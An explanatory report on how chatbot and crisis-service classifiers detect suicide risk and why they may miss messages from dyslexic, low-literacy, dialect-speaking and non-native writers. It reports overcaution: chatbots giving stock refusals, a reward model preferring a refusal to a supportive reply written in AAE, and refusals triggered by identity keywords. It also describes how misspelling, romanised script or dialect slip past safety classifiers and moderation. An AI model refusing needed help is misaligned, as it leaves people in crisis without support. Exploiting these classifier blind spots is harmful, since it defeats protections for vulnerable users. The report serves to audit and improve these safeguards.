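# Crisis detection for dyslexic, low-literacy, dialect-speaking and non-native users

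## How a chatbot detects a crisis and whose writing it must read

Crisis detection means recognising from a person's words that they may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Counsellors on crisis lines do this in conversation. Chatbots and online health services increasingly use software that assesses a typed message and helps determine the response. Published tests of this software mostly use ordinary written English. Many people write differently because they are dyslexic, had little schooling, or use a dialect or a second or third language, and the software may work less well on their messages.

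Few researchers have tested this directly on messages that express suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute distress. Much of the available evidence comes from proxy tasks, such as detecting toxic language or emotion, and those results may or may not carry over to crisis detection.

Such messages are rare, but many people send them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. The 0.15% would then be over 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026). The NPR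 story also cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 US adults used digital tools for their mental health, and a *JAMA Pediatrics* study that found as many as 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults doing so. "Digital tools" covers more than chatbots, so the adult figure is an upper limit on chatbot use.

OpenAI's estimate can include only the conversations that its own systems recognise. If those systems miss the way some group writes, the estimate leaves that group out.

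### One message through the system

When someone tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive, what happens next depends on the product. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that chatbots detect and respond to risk in "different, often opaque, ways". OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have published enough to trace the main steps.

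Two detectors usually check the message. One is a safety classifier, a model that scores messages for a particular kind of risk and is often separate from the chatbot. Anthropic runs a small classifier on active Claude.ai conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, the site shows a banner with sources of help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company also runs classifiers on its chatbot's replies and automatically blocks those that break the model's safety training.

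The other detector is the language model that writes the reply, since it has to interpret the message to answer it. Developers shape how the model responds to distress. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers during training, and with a system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation. Either detector can fail while the other works, so a person might get a sympathetic reply without a banner, or a banner above a reply that misses their distress.

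In 2025, OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Since May 2026, it has also described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later conversations. These summaries can help only if the system detected the first warning sign. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that its safety updates raised safe responses by 39% in its hard multi-conversation tests of suicide and self-harm.

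A classifier scores each message, and the service treats a message as a crisis if its score is above a threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

Both companies train their models to acknowledge the person's feelings in the reply and to withhold instructions for self-harm. The reply, or a banner beside it, should also include a referral to a crisis line, emergency service or other human help. ChatGPT refers people in the US to the 988 lifeline, people in the UK to Samaritans and most others to an international directory. Anthropic's published protocol matches the services in its banner to the user's location but makes no provision for the user's language. Claude may also offer Anthropic's digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through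 moments of suicidal thinking.

In some cases the message reaches a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief notice that includes none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The feature covers only users who have set it up, and OpenAI has not released adoption numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the feature did not work in voice mode as of September 2026. This is a gap for people who talk to the chatbot because they find writing hard. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was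 not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

The companies have published an outline of the process and some test scores for the replies. Neither company's account gives the threshold, the share of real crises that its deployed classifier misses, or any breakdown by how users write. These figures would show whether detection works equally well for everyone. Human reviewers cannot catch crises that the automated monitoring misses, because they only see what it passes to them.

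### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Two error rates describe a detector. The invented counts below are for 10,000 messages, 100 of them from people truly at risk.

| | System flags it | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly at risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of truly at-risk messages that the system fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. It equals 1 minus sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of messages without risk that the system flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Even at this rate, about 85% of the alarms in the table are false, because messages without risk are much more common.

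Lowering the threshold catches more of the 100 but also raises more false alarms. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own measurements and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 at-risk messages, and dyslexic writers sent 20 of the 100 and 6 of the 10 it missed. Their miss rate is 30% and everyone else's is 5%, but the published figure is 10%. This can happen with a single threshold for all users if the classifier gives misspelled messages lower scores. Detecting the gap requires a subgroup audit, which measures error rates separately for each group.

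### Two detectors built for crisis services

Chatbot companies do not publish these rates for their classifiers, but the builders of some specialised systems do. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, described a detector for patients' chat messages at Cerebral, a US telehealth company. A filter first drops every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A statistical model then scores the rest based on the words and short phrases they contain. The detector's targets include domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else, as well as suicide and self-harm.

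To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and settled on 20. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the model's probabilities are accurate, it is worth flagging any message whose probability *p* of being a crisis satisfies 20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The deployed system used a lower cut-off of 1%.

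Over one month and 102,471 patient messages, the team reported a miss rate of 2.5% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Crisis specialists typically triaged a message within about 10 minutes, whereas responses had previously taken over 9 hours on average. The true miss rate is probably higher. The team counted a message as a miss only if staff later recognised it as a crisis and recorded it, so a message that both the software and the staff misread counted as harmless. The paper is inconsistent about the word filter, the part most vulnerable to unusual spelling. The filter stopped 4 real crises according to the error analysis, but 28 according to the table of messages, which would be about 5% of all real crises.

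Swaminathan and colleagues checked one subgroup, patients aged 18 to 21, partly because young people's slang might make the model less accurate. The miss rate was again about 2%, but the group had so few crises that the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%. They did not report results by dialect, literacy or first language.

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, took 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western US, and trained models to identify the 15% that counsellors had rated above low risk. A neural network missed 38% of these higher-risk conversations with a 7% false-alarm rate, while a simpler model based on word counts missed 60% with a 2% false-alarm rate. The two were almost equally good at ranking conversations by risk, so much of the difference comes from the threshold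 each used to flag a conversation.

The 38% isn't comparable to Cerebral's 2.5% because everyone in the SafeUT data had already contacted a crisis service, and many of the "lower risk" conversations discussed suicide too. The labels were also questionable. When reviewers reread the 32 higher-risk conversations that the best neural model had missed, they judged almost half to be lower risk.

### How well chatbots do in ordinary English

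*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed independent test of chatbots' replies to users in crisis. The study pooled about 239,000 user messages from 12 public mental-health datasets, which included forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations, and drew a test set of just over 2,000. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, sorted these into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" category, which held about 60% of them. The study used this model because its labels agreed best with those of four human experts on a smaller sample. The experts agreed with one another only about two-thirds of the time, so the boundary of a crisis is unclear even in ordinary English.

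Five chatbots then answered every message three times, with no earlier conversation and no added instructions. The same gpt-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that clinicians and people with lived experience had helped to write. Its scores were within one point of human raters' scores 84% of the time, while two human raters were that close to each other 95% of the time. It was also one of the five chatbots tested, which could have biased its scoring, although its own replies received the lowest average score.

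Explicit disclosures generally got reliable replies. On messages about suicidal thoughts, 98% of replies from gpt-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, scored in the top third of the scale. The share for gpt-4o-mini was 70%, largely because it repeatedly apologised and declined to help in stock phrases. The share of harmful replies to suicidal messages ranged from 0.35% for gpt-5-nano to 6.4% for xAI's grok-4-fast. For messages about self-harm, the same two models had higher rates of harmful replies, at 1.2% and 17.5%.

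All five models were weak at handling indirect messages. When people hinted at their state or asked for information without saying why, the models tended to answer the literal question. In one case, gpt-4o-mini misread a veiled suicidal message as a question about leaving a job. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues observed this even when a model could label the message as a crisis if asked, so recognising risk and acting on it are partly separate abilities. They based this finding on reading individual replies and report no separate error rate for indirect messages.

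The companies' own tests show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages with clear risk. In longer conversations of varying severity, Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. OpenAI scored GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 suicide and self-harm conversations chosen for their difficulty. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models and may well do better.

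A good chatbot handles a plain statement of suicidal intent well nearly every time and a hint less dependably. Nonstandard writing could plausibly make a plain statement as hard to handle as a hint, because what is explicit to the writer may not be explicit to the model. The forum posts in *Between Help and Harm* must contain some typos and slang, but the paper did not compare them with cleaner text.

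### Four groups of writers

Nonstandard writing is text that departs from the standard written language through error, dialect, second-language use or choice. The reason for the departure determines which parts of the message remain regular enough for a detector to use.

Dyslexia is a learning difficulty that mainly affects accurate, fluent word reading and spelling. A dyslexic writer may know a word well and still spell it by sound, swap or drop letters, or write a different word that sounds the same. They may also spell the same word two ways in one message. Their vocabulary and thinking may be as rich as anyone's.

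People with low literacy also misspell words, but their messages tend to differ in content too. Someone who finds writing difficult will often write less, using common words and little punctuation, and may leave out background needed to make the meaning clear, which a spelling corrector cannot restore.

Dialects of English and other languages have their own rules, so dialect features are not errors. African American English (AAE), which some papers call AAVE or AAL, is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. Standard English does not mark this difference in the verb "to be", so software that "corrects" both sentences to "she is working" loses it.

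Second-language English carries over features of the writer's first language. Russian and Mandarin have no equivalent of "the", so their speakers often leave it out. Idioms are a bigger concern for crisis detection, because a phrase that clearly signals despair in one language can sound odd or harmless when translated word for word into English. Many bilingual people also code-switch, using two or more languages in one message or conversation, and the most important words may not be in English.

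Most people who use slang and texting abbreviations do so by choice and can write differently. People in all four groups use them, as do people outside those groups. The groups also overlap. A dyslexic teenager may speak AAE, and an immigrant may have had little schooling in any language. A service usually has only the text, and it can't tell from a missing letter alone whether the cause is dyslexia, a second language or a cracked phone screen.

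## How nonstandard writing changes a classifier's score

A detector turns a message into a score in several steps, and unusual spelling or grammar can change the result at each one. Two messages that mean the same thing to a human reader can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Researchers have mostly studied these steps on proxy tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech. Their results show how a crisis classifier could go wrong, and in which direction, but not how often one does.

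### Keyword lists

The simplest detector compares each word in a message with a list and ignores everything else. A listed word with one wrong letter no longer matches, so it adds nothing to the score, even if a person would easily recognize it. Adding misspellings to the list helps only with the common ones, because there are more than 400 ways to misspell an eight-letter word with a single slip. Cerebral's detector begins with such a list.

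A word list can fail completely when a language is written in a different alphabet. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a list of offensive words on test messages in eleven languages. The Hindi messages were in Latin letters, as people often type Hindi online, but the list's Hindi words were in Devanagari, so it matched nothing. It missed every hateful message and raised no false alarms. Anyone who checked only the false-alarm rate would have thought that Hindi speakers got the best service.

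Statistical models that count words have a similar weakness, since a spelling that never appeared in training has no weight. However, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which errors in up to 40% of words did less damage than expected when software sorted documents by topic. A long document contains many clues to its topic, but a crisis message may be one line long, with all the evidence in two or three words.

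### From words to pieces

Neural models first split text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly letters) and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, usually between 30,000 and 200,000 tokens. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words and spellings stay split into several.

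| Written form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| young | young |
| youneg | you + neg |
| doing | doing |
| doin | do + in |
| teh, with a vocabulary of 32,000 | te + h |
| teh, with a vocabulary of 64,000 | teh |

The "youneg" example comes from Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, and the others from Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*. Neither "you" nor "neg" has anything to do with age, so the model has to infer the meaning from unrelated pieces. "Doin" is split even though it is a regular spelling of a common pronunciation. "Teh" is such a common typo that it gets its own token in a large enough vocabulary. How a word is split also depends on the text used to build the tokeniser. When Wegmann and colleagues built one from tweets, "lmao" was one token, but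 in one built from Wikipedia it was three.

They also tested small BERT-type language models, which developers often use as classifiers. One model averaged 81.7 on clean text across four tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. Its score fell to 68.4 with simulated misspellings and to 79.7 with simulated dialect grammar. The misspellings were heavy, affecting four of the six words in one sample question. A model whose tokeniser had a vocabulary of only 500 tokens, and so split nearly everything into short pieces, scored higher on misspelled text (71.6) but lower on clean text (78.5). A developer who tests only on clean text would choose the larger vocabulary.

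### From pieces to a score

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the token appears, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A classifier that has learned to associate a word's vector with risk may get a quite different vector when someone misspells the word. Sperduti and Moreo report that Benamar and colleagues (2022) tested two French versions of BERT on 100 misspelled words from each of three kinds of text: legal, medical and email. On a scale where 100% means that two vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity between a misspelled word and its correct form was 19% in legal text, 27% in emails and 39% in medical text.

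Later layers adjust the vectors to fit the rest of the sentence and can repair some of this damage. The final layer then adds up the evidence for risk. The total, called the logit and written *z*, can be any number, and the logistic function converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a classifier starts every message at a logit of −1.5, because most messages are harmless, and two phrases in one message add 1.0 and 0.9. The logit is then 0.4 and the score is 0.60, so a service with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. If the writer spells the second phrase in a way the classifier does not recognise, the logit drops to −0.5, the score drops to 0.38, and the service misses the message even though the writer is in just as much danger.

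A message that starts with a higher score can lose the same amount and still be flagged. If its logit falls from 2.0 to 1.1, its score drops from 0.88 to 0.75, still well above the threshold. Misspelling should therefore do most harm to borderline messages, such as the hints that chatbots already handle less well in ordinary English. A low threshold also allows a larger loss. Cerebral's cut-off of 1% corresponds to a logit of about −4.6, so the logit of the message in the example could fall by almost 5 points before that model missed it, although the word list that screens messages before the model has no such margin.

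Dialect can instead raise the score. If annotators marked training examples in AAE as risky more often than those in standard English, a form such as "she be working" may add to the score of a message that is only about long shifts. A harmless message at −0.6 scores 0.35 and is not flagged. If dialect features add 0.9, it reaches 0.3, scores 0.57 and causes a false alarm. A classifier could score the same people's everyday grammar too high and their words for despair too low, and moving the threshold could not fix both errors.

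Shifts this large occur between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier on harmless messages that resembled hate speech, and its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless French messages and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It missed 54% of the hateful messages in French and 25% in Portuguese. It could not reliably tell harmless messages from hateful ones in either language, so the general level of its scores in each language largely determined whether it wrongly flagged harmless messages or missed hateful ones.

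### How training creates the gap

Language models learn most of what they know about language during pretraining, from huge collections of text taken largely from the web. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic dialect classifier to look for AAE in 12 open collections. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general collections, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

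Even these shares may be too high. Three native speakers of AAE read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had selected from one collection, C4. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts it had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier must also have missed some real AAE, which would lower the shares.

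Part of the shortage comes from the automatic filters developers use to remove text that looks offensive, badly written or not English. Deas and colleagues compared 16 such filters and found that 13 were more likely to discard AAE than standard English. C4's creators used a simpler filter, a list of blocked words. By the paper's counts, this list removed about 37% of the documents labelled as AAE and about 8% of all documents. The list also made sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much rarer, though they had been the most common AAE feature before filtering.

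The AAE that remains is often unrepresentative of how people talk. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered collection probably did not come from a native speaker, and some were advertisements from company accounts. Better filters would solve only part of this problem, because few transcripts of natural AAE conversation are online to collect, and most of the 16 filters already favoured them over tweets and song lyrics. The study could not examine the private data behind commercial chatbots, and it did not measure how the shortage affects any classifier.

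Labeling mistakes are a second cause. A classifier learns from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, so it also learns their mistakes. In a 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, which made them less likely to label it offensive, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. Crisis labels could be wrong in either direction. An annotator who does not know a phrase may mark a desperate message as harmless, and the classifier will learn to give similar messages low scores. If the test set has the same wrong labels, these misses will count as correct answers.

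To train a chatbot further, developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, in the original standard English and in an AAE version produced by rule-based software. All 17 models picked the better reply less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

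In one case, the user asked where to have a sick dog put down. When the replies were in standard English, the reward model preferred one that offered emotional support and suggested talking to a vet. When they were in African American English (AAE), it preferred a refusal. The user's question was the same both times, so the difference came from the model scoring support too low when it was written in AAE, not from misunderstanding the user.

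The artificial dialect may explain some of the results. Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated the output of one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six reward models scored the standard English significantly higher, while nine scored the AAE higher. This test is also flawed, because the texts were mostly tweets and were scored without a prompt.

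When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in standard English. This is not necessarily bad for users, since Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Reward models influence how a chatbot replies, but they do not normally affect the score from a separate safety classifier, which depends more on its own labels and training data.

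### Why large models cope better with misspelling

Misspellings greatly reduced the accuracy of older neural models. In one result from Sperduti and Moreo's survey, RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, lost 33% in accuracy on text classification. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also lost accuracy, but less than smaller models did.

One likely reason is that the web text used to train large models contains many examples of common errors. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models performed better on text with errors based on real keyboard layouts than on text with random errors.

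Context also helps. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied words that become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". They removed such words from more than 2.5 million sentences and had BERT choose which of the possible words fitted each gap. It chose correctly about 97% of the time, but it usually had only two or three words to choose from, and the rest of each sentence was clean. Context helps much less when most of the words in a message contain errors.

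Tsuji and colleagues looked inside several models to see where the repair happens. They gave each model a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. They used only definitions that the model had answered correctly, then inserted one stray letter or digit into the most important word. In the early or late layers, depending on the model, some neurons seem to recover the misspelled word from the pieces next to it, while neurons in the middle layers draw on the wider sentence. Google's Gemma 2 still got 86% right with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

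Errors in the text also lower the scores of larger models. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. With one error for every ten words, average scores fell by 9.9% for the smallest model in the Gemma 3 family and by 3.7% for the largest. The task mattered as much as the model's size. At this error rate, scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only slightly, while reading comprehension scores in the Qwen family fell from just over 50 to about 45. The first result is mildly encouraging for crisis detection, which is also a judgement about meaning rather than a calculation in several steps. But Zhao and colleagues simulated typing slips, and people who spell by sound make different errors.

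A safety classifier may handle nonstandard writing less well than the chatbot does. It has to score many messages quickly and cheaply, so developers have good reason to keep it small, as Anthropic does. It may also receive less of the conversation. The chatbot may understand a badly misspelled message about wanting to die and reply with care, while the classifier scores the message too low to trigger a banner or a human review.

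A classifier's size can affect how many harmful messages it misses. Sabadin and colleagues tested Alibaba's safety classifier Qwen3Guard, which comes in several sizes, on hateful messages that contained no slurs or swearing. The version with 0.6 billion parameters missed 15% of these messages in English and 42% in Polish, while the version with 8 billion missed 9% and 19%.

### Does moderation respond to words or to behaviour?

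Sabadin and colleagues argue that misses and false alarms have the same cause: moderation systems judge harm by vocabulary and surface form, when they should judge what a message does. A dialect feature or a reclaimed slur causes a false alarm because it looks like abuse. The system misses a polite request to keep a secret from one's parents because it contains no suspicious word. They argue that harmful behaviours, such as isolating someone or demanding money, are much the same in every language, although the words for them differ. A detector that recognised the behaviour should therefore treat groups of users more evenly.

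The paper tests only the claim about existing systems. Its test set pairs two kinds of message in each of eleven languages. One kind is harmless but resembles hate speech, such as a message quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The other is hateful but contains no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A system that relies on particular words can be expected to confuse the two. The figures below, for three of the languages, are false-alarm rates on the harmless messages and miss rates on the hateful ones.

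| System | English: false alarms / misses | Arabic: false alarms / misses | Hindi in Latin letters: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

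Because error rates depend on the threshold, the team also measured how well each system ranked hateful messages above harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did reliably worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless messages as hateful. The larger Qwen3Guard ranked messages much better than the smaller one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, where it had higher miss rates. A larger classifier can therefore improve on average while widening the gap between groups.

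These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because a system may confuse the two kinds of message either by relying on individual words or by processing Arabic poorly. The clearest evidence for reliance on words comes from an earlier English test by Röttger and colleagues (2021), which the paper cites. Four hate-speech detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs right. They had apparently learned that swearing can be harmless, but not that slurs can be.

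The findings also call for caution because the test messages are artificial and developers built the three guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers also have roles at Tuteliq, which sells detection of harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in the argument. They disclose this and did not test any Tuteliq product.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open chatbot models to complete 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, for example as a Black man, and others signalled it only through an instruction in AAE or Singapore English. Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate, while the dialect instructions brought it close to zero. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react too strongly to explicit keywords. However,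 each dialect appeared in only one scripted instruction, and the text to complete stayed in standard English. The dialect instructions were also more casual than the standard one, which might account for some of the difference.

In crisis detection, "behaviour" has to mean what a person reveals about their state or intentions, because nobody is doing something to someone else. With that change, the argument fits well. People use words about death in jokes, song lyrics and homework, and someone in danger may say goodbye or give away a pet without using any of them. However, Sabadin and colleagues concede that judging behaviour still requires knowledge of the language, so developers using their approach would still have to collect examples from people who misspell, write in a dialect or mix languages.

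## Misspelled messages from dyslexic and low-literacy writers

Researchers often test how software copes with bad spelling by adding random typos to clean text. Dyslexic people make different errors, and people with low literacy may write messages that are hard to interpret even when every word is spelled correctly. No published study appears to have tested crisis detection on messages from writers known to belong to either group. The closest evidence comes from teenagers' phone entries and medical chatbots, and each covers only part of the problem.

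### How dyslexic spelling differs from typing slips

A dyslexic writer is more likely to have trouble matching letters to sounds, and may write "fone" for "phone". This differs from a typo, where the writer knows the spelling but hits the wrong key. In *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia*, Rello, Bayarri and colleagues (2014) analysed 2,654 errors from English texts by dyslexic children and 1,171 from Spanish texts. They found six kinds of error, shown here with their English examples.

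| Kind of error | Written | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | arround | around |
| Missing letter | emty | empty |
| Wrong letter | scholl | school |
| Letters in the wrong order | littel | little |
| Broken word boundary | alot; mis understanding | a lot; misunderstanding |
| Wrong word ending | warnment | warning |

One word can contain several errors, as in "probley" for "probably". Word-boundary errors can also change the apparent meaning. Writing "misunderstanding" as "mis understanding" leaves "understanding" as a separate word, with nearly the opposite meaning.

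Writers without dyslexia make many of the same errors as dyslexic writers, but in different proportions. Rose and Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, trained a neural network to detect whether a misspelling came from a dyslexic writer. It was right 93% of the time on writers who were not in its training data. The strongest clues were confused vowels and spellings that sound right when read aloud. They also cite Landerl and Wimmer, who found that dyslexic children made different patterns of errors from other children who spelled at the same level.

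A chatbot could not use this network to repair messages, because the network requires the intended word as input. Rose and Chakraborty also warn against using such tools to screen people for dyslexia without their knowledge.

A word spelled by sound can look very different from its correct spelling. A common measure of the distance between two spellings is the smallest number of letters added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. A slip on one key usually gives a distance of 1. "Becos" is 3 away from "because" but only 1 away from "becks", an English word for streams. Software that looks for the nearest word by letters will choose "becks", while software that compares sounds has a better chance of finding "because".

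### Why a wrong word is harder to repair than a non-word

A reader or a spellchecker can tell at once that "emty" is a misspelling, because it is not a word, and only has to work out what the writer meant. If someone writes "witch" for "which", software has to detect the error before it can correct it, and a dictionary check won't find it. A language model may split "emty" into unusual tokens, but "witch" looks like any other word and has a meaning the writer didn't intend.

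Suppose a message says "the house is so quite now". The odds that the writer meant "quiet" depend on how well each word fits the sentence and on how often this person confuses the two:

odds of "quiet" = (fit of "quiet" ÷ fit of "quite") × (chance of writing "quite" for "quiet" ÷ chance of writing "quite" correctly)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "quiet" fits the rest of the message 50 times better than "quite", and that a dyslexic writer types "quite" for "quiet" 10% of the time and writes "quite" correctly 90% of the time. The odds are then 50 × 0.10/0.90, or about 5.6 to 1 in favour of "quiet". Software that assumes an average writer, who makes the swap 1% of the time, calculates 50 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.5 to 1, and leaves the wrong word in place. Shorter messages provide less context. If the message is only "so quite" and "quiet" fits just 5 times better, the odds are about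 0.6 to 1 even with the correct 10% rate.

Large language models use context in a similar way without an explicit formula, and they probably recover many such words. How often they do so in dyslexic people's messages about distress is unknown.

### Suicidal thoughts among people with reading difficulties

A high miss rate does more harm in a group whose members are more often at risk. If dyslexic users sent twice as many at-risk messages per person as other users, and a detector missed twice the share of those messages, it would miss four times as many per person. Some studies suggest that dyslexic people are at higher risk, but there are few such studies.

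Gagliano, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Suicide*, reviewed 127 articles and noted a lack of research on suicidality in young people with specific learning disorder, a diagnosis that covers dyslexia and difficulties with writing and arithmetic. The clearest figures they cite come from a nationally representative 2012 survey of 21,744 people in Canada. Of those with a specific learning disorder, 11.1% had ever attempted suicide, compared with 2.7% of everyone else.

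Childhood adversity confounds this comparison. According to Gagliano and colleagues, it was the only factor that significantly accounted for the link. It may not explain the whole link, because a 2018 analysis by Fuller-Thomson and colleagues found a higher risk even after adjusting for childhood trauma, mental disorders and substance abuse. A one-time survey can't show that the learning disorder caused the attempts, and these figures don't separate dyslexia from other learning disorders.

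Misiak, Samochowiec and colleagues (2023), in *Association of sociodemographic, proximal, and distal clinical factors with current suicidal ideation*, surveyed 3,000 Polish adults aged 18 to 35 who had never had psychiatric treatment. Those who reported more reading difficulty were more likely to report suicidal thoughts, even after the team adjusted for depression, insomnia, childhood trauma, symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other factors. Depression, insomnia and mild psychotic-like experiences explained part of the link. Lower education was associated with suicidal thoughts only before the team adjusted for the other factors.

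The sample was not representative, since participants came through social media and survey websites and recruited others. An online questionnaire may also put off the people who find reading hardest. The team counted anyone as having suicidal thoughts who gave a positive answer to a single question covering both thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of self-harm.

Clinical studies provide little evidence about dyslexia itself. Cardillo, Di Modica and colleagues (2025), in *Suicidal risk and psychopathological profiles in adolescents with neurodevelopmental disorders*, assessed 127 patients aged 11 to 18 in Italy, 41 of whom had a specific learning disorder. Patients at risk of suicide had more difficulty managing their emotions and had more adverse experiences. All the patients had a neurodevelopmental disorder and many had several, so the study cannot show whether a reading difficulty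 raises the risk.

### What tests with random typos can show

Random typos are easy to add, so a clean message can be tested against a misspelled copy. If their scores differ, the spelling is the likely cause. This test quickly shows whether a word list fails when one letter is wrong.

In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo found only a few studies of misspelling in large language models and report that performance dropped in all of them. A later study, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), found much less damage. It added spelling errors to students' answers, which a system based on a language model then scored. The average score barely changed until the errors reached about 30% of characters. It fell sharply once they reached 40%, when the text began to look like random letters.

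The stable average is impressive, but an average can stay the same while some scores rise and others fall. A crisis detector has to place each message on the correct side of a threshold. The result also comes from artificial errors in schoolwork, so it is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle dyslexic people's messages.

Random typos seldom spell a word by its sound, and only occasionally produce another real word. They also fall on easy and hard words alike, whereas dyslexic people have more trouble with long and uncommon words, according to Rello and colleagues. A phonetic spelling such as "fone" probably appears many times in the online text used to train a model, so the model may interpret it more easily than a random string. But a real word in the wrong place may be harder to interpret than either.

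Repeated messages give a detector more chances to identify a person at risk, but consistent misspellings can reduce this benefit. Suppose a detector misses 30% of one person's at-risk messages. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if the person misspells the same important word the same way each time, the detector may well miss all five. Dyslexic writers who vary their spelling would have a better chance of having at least one message detected.

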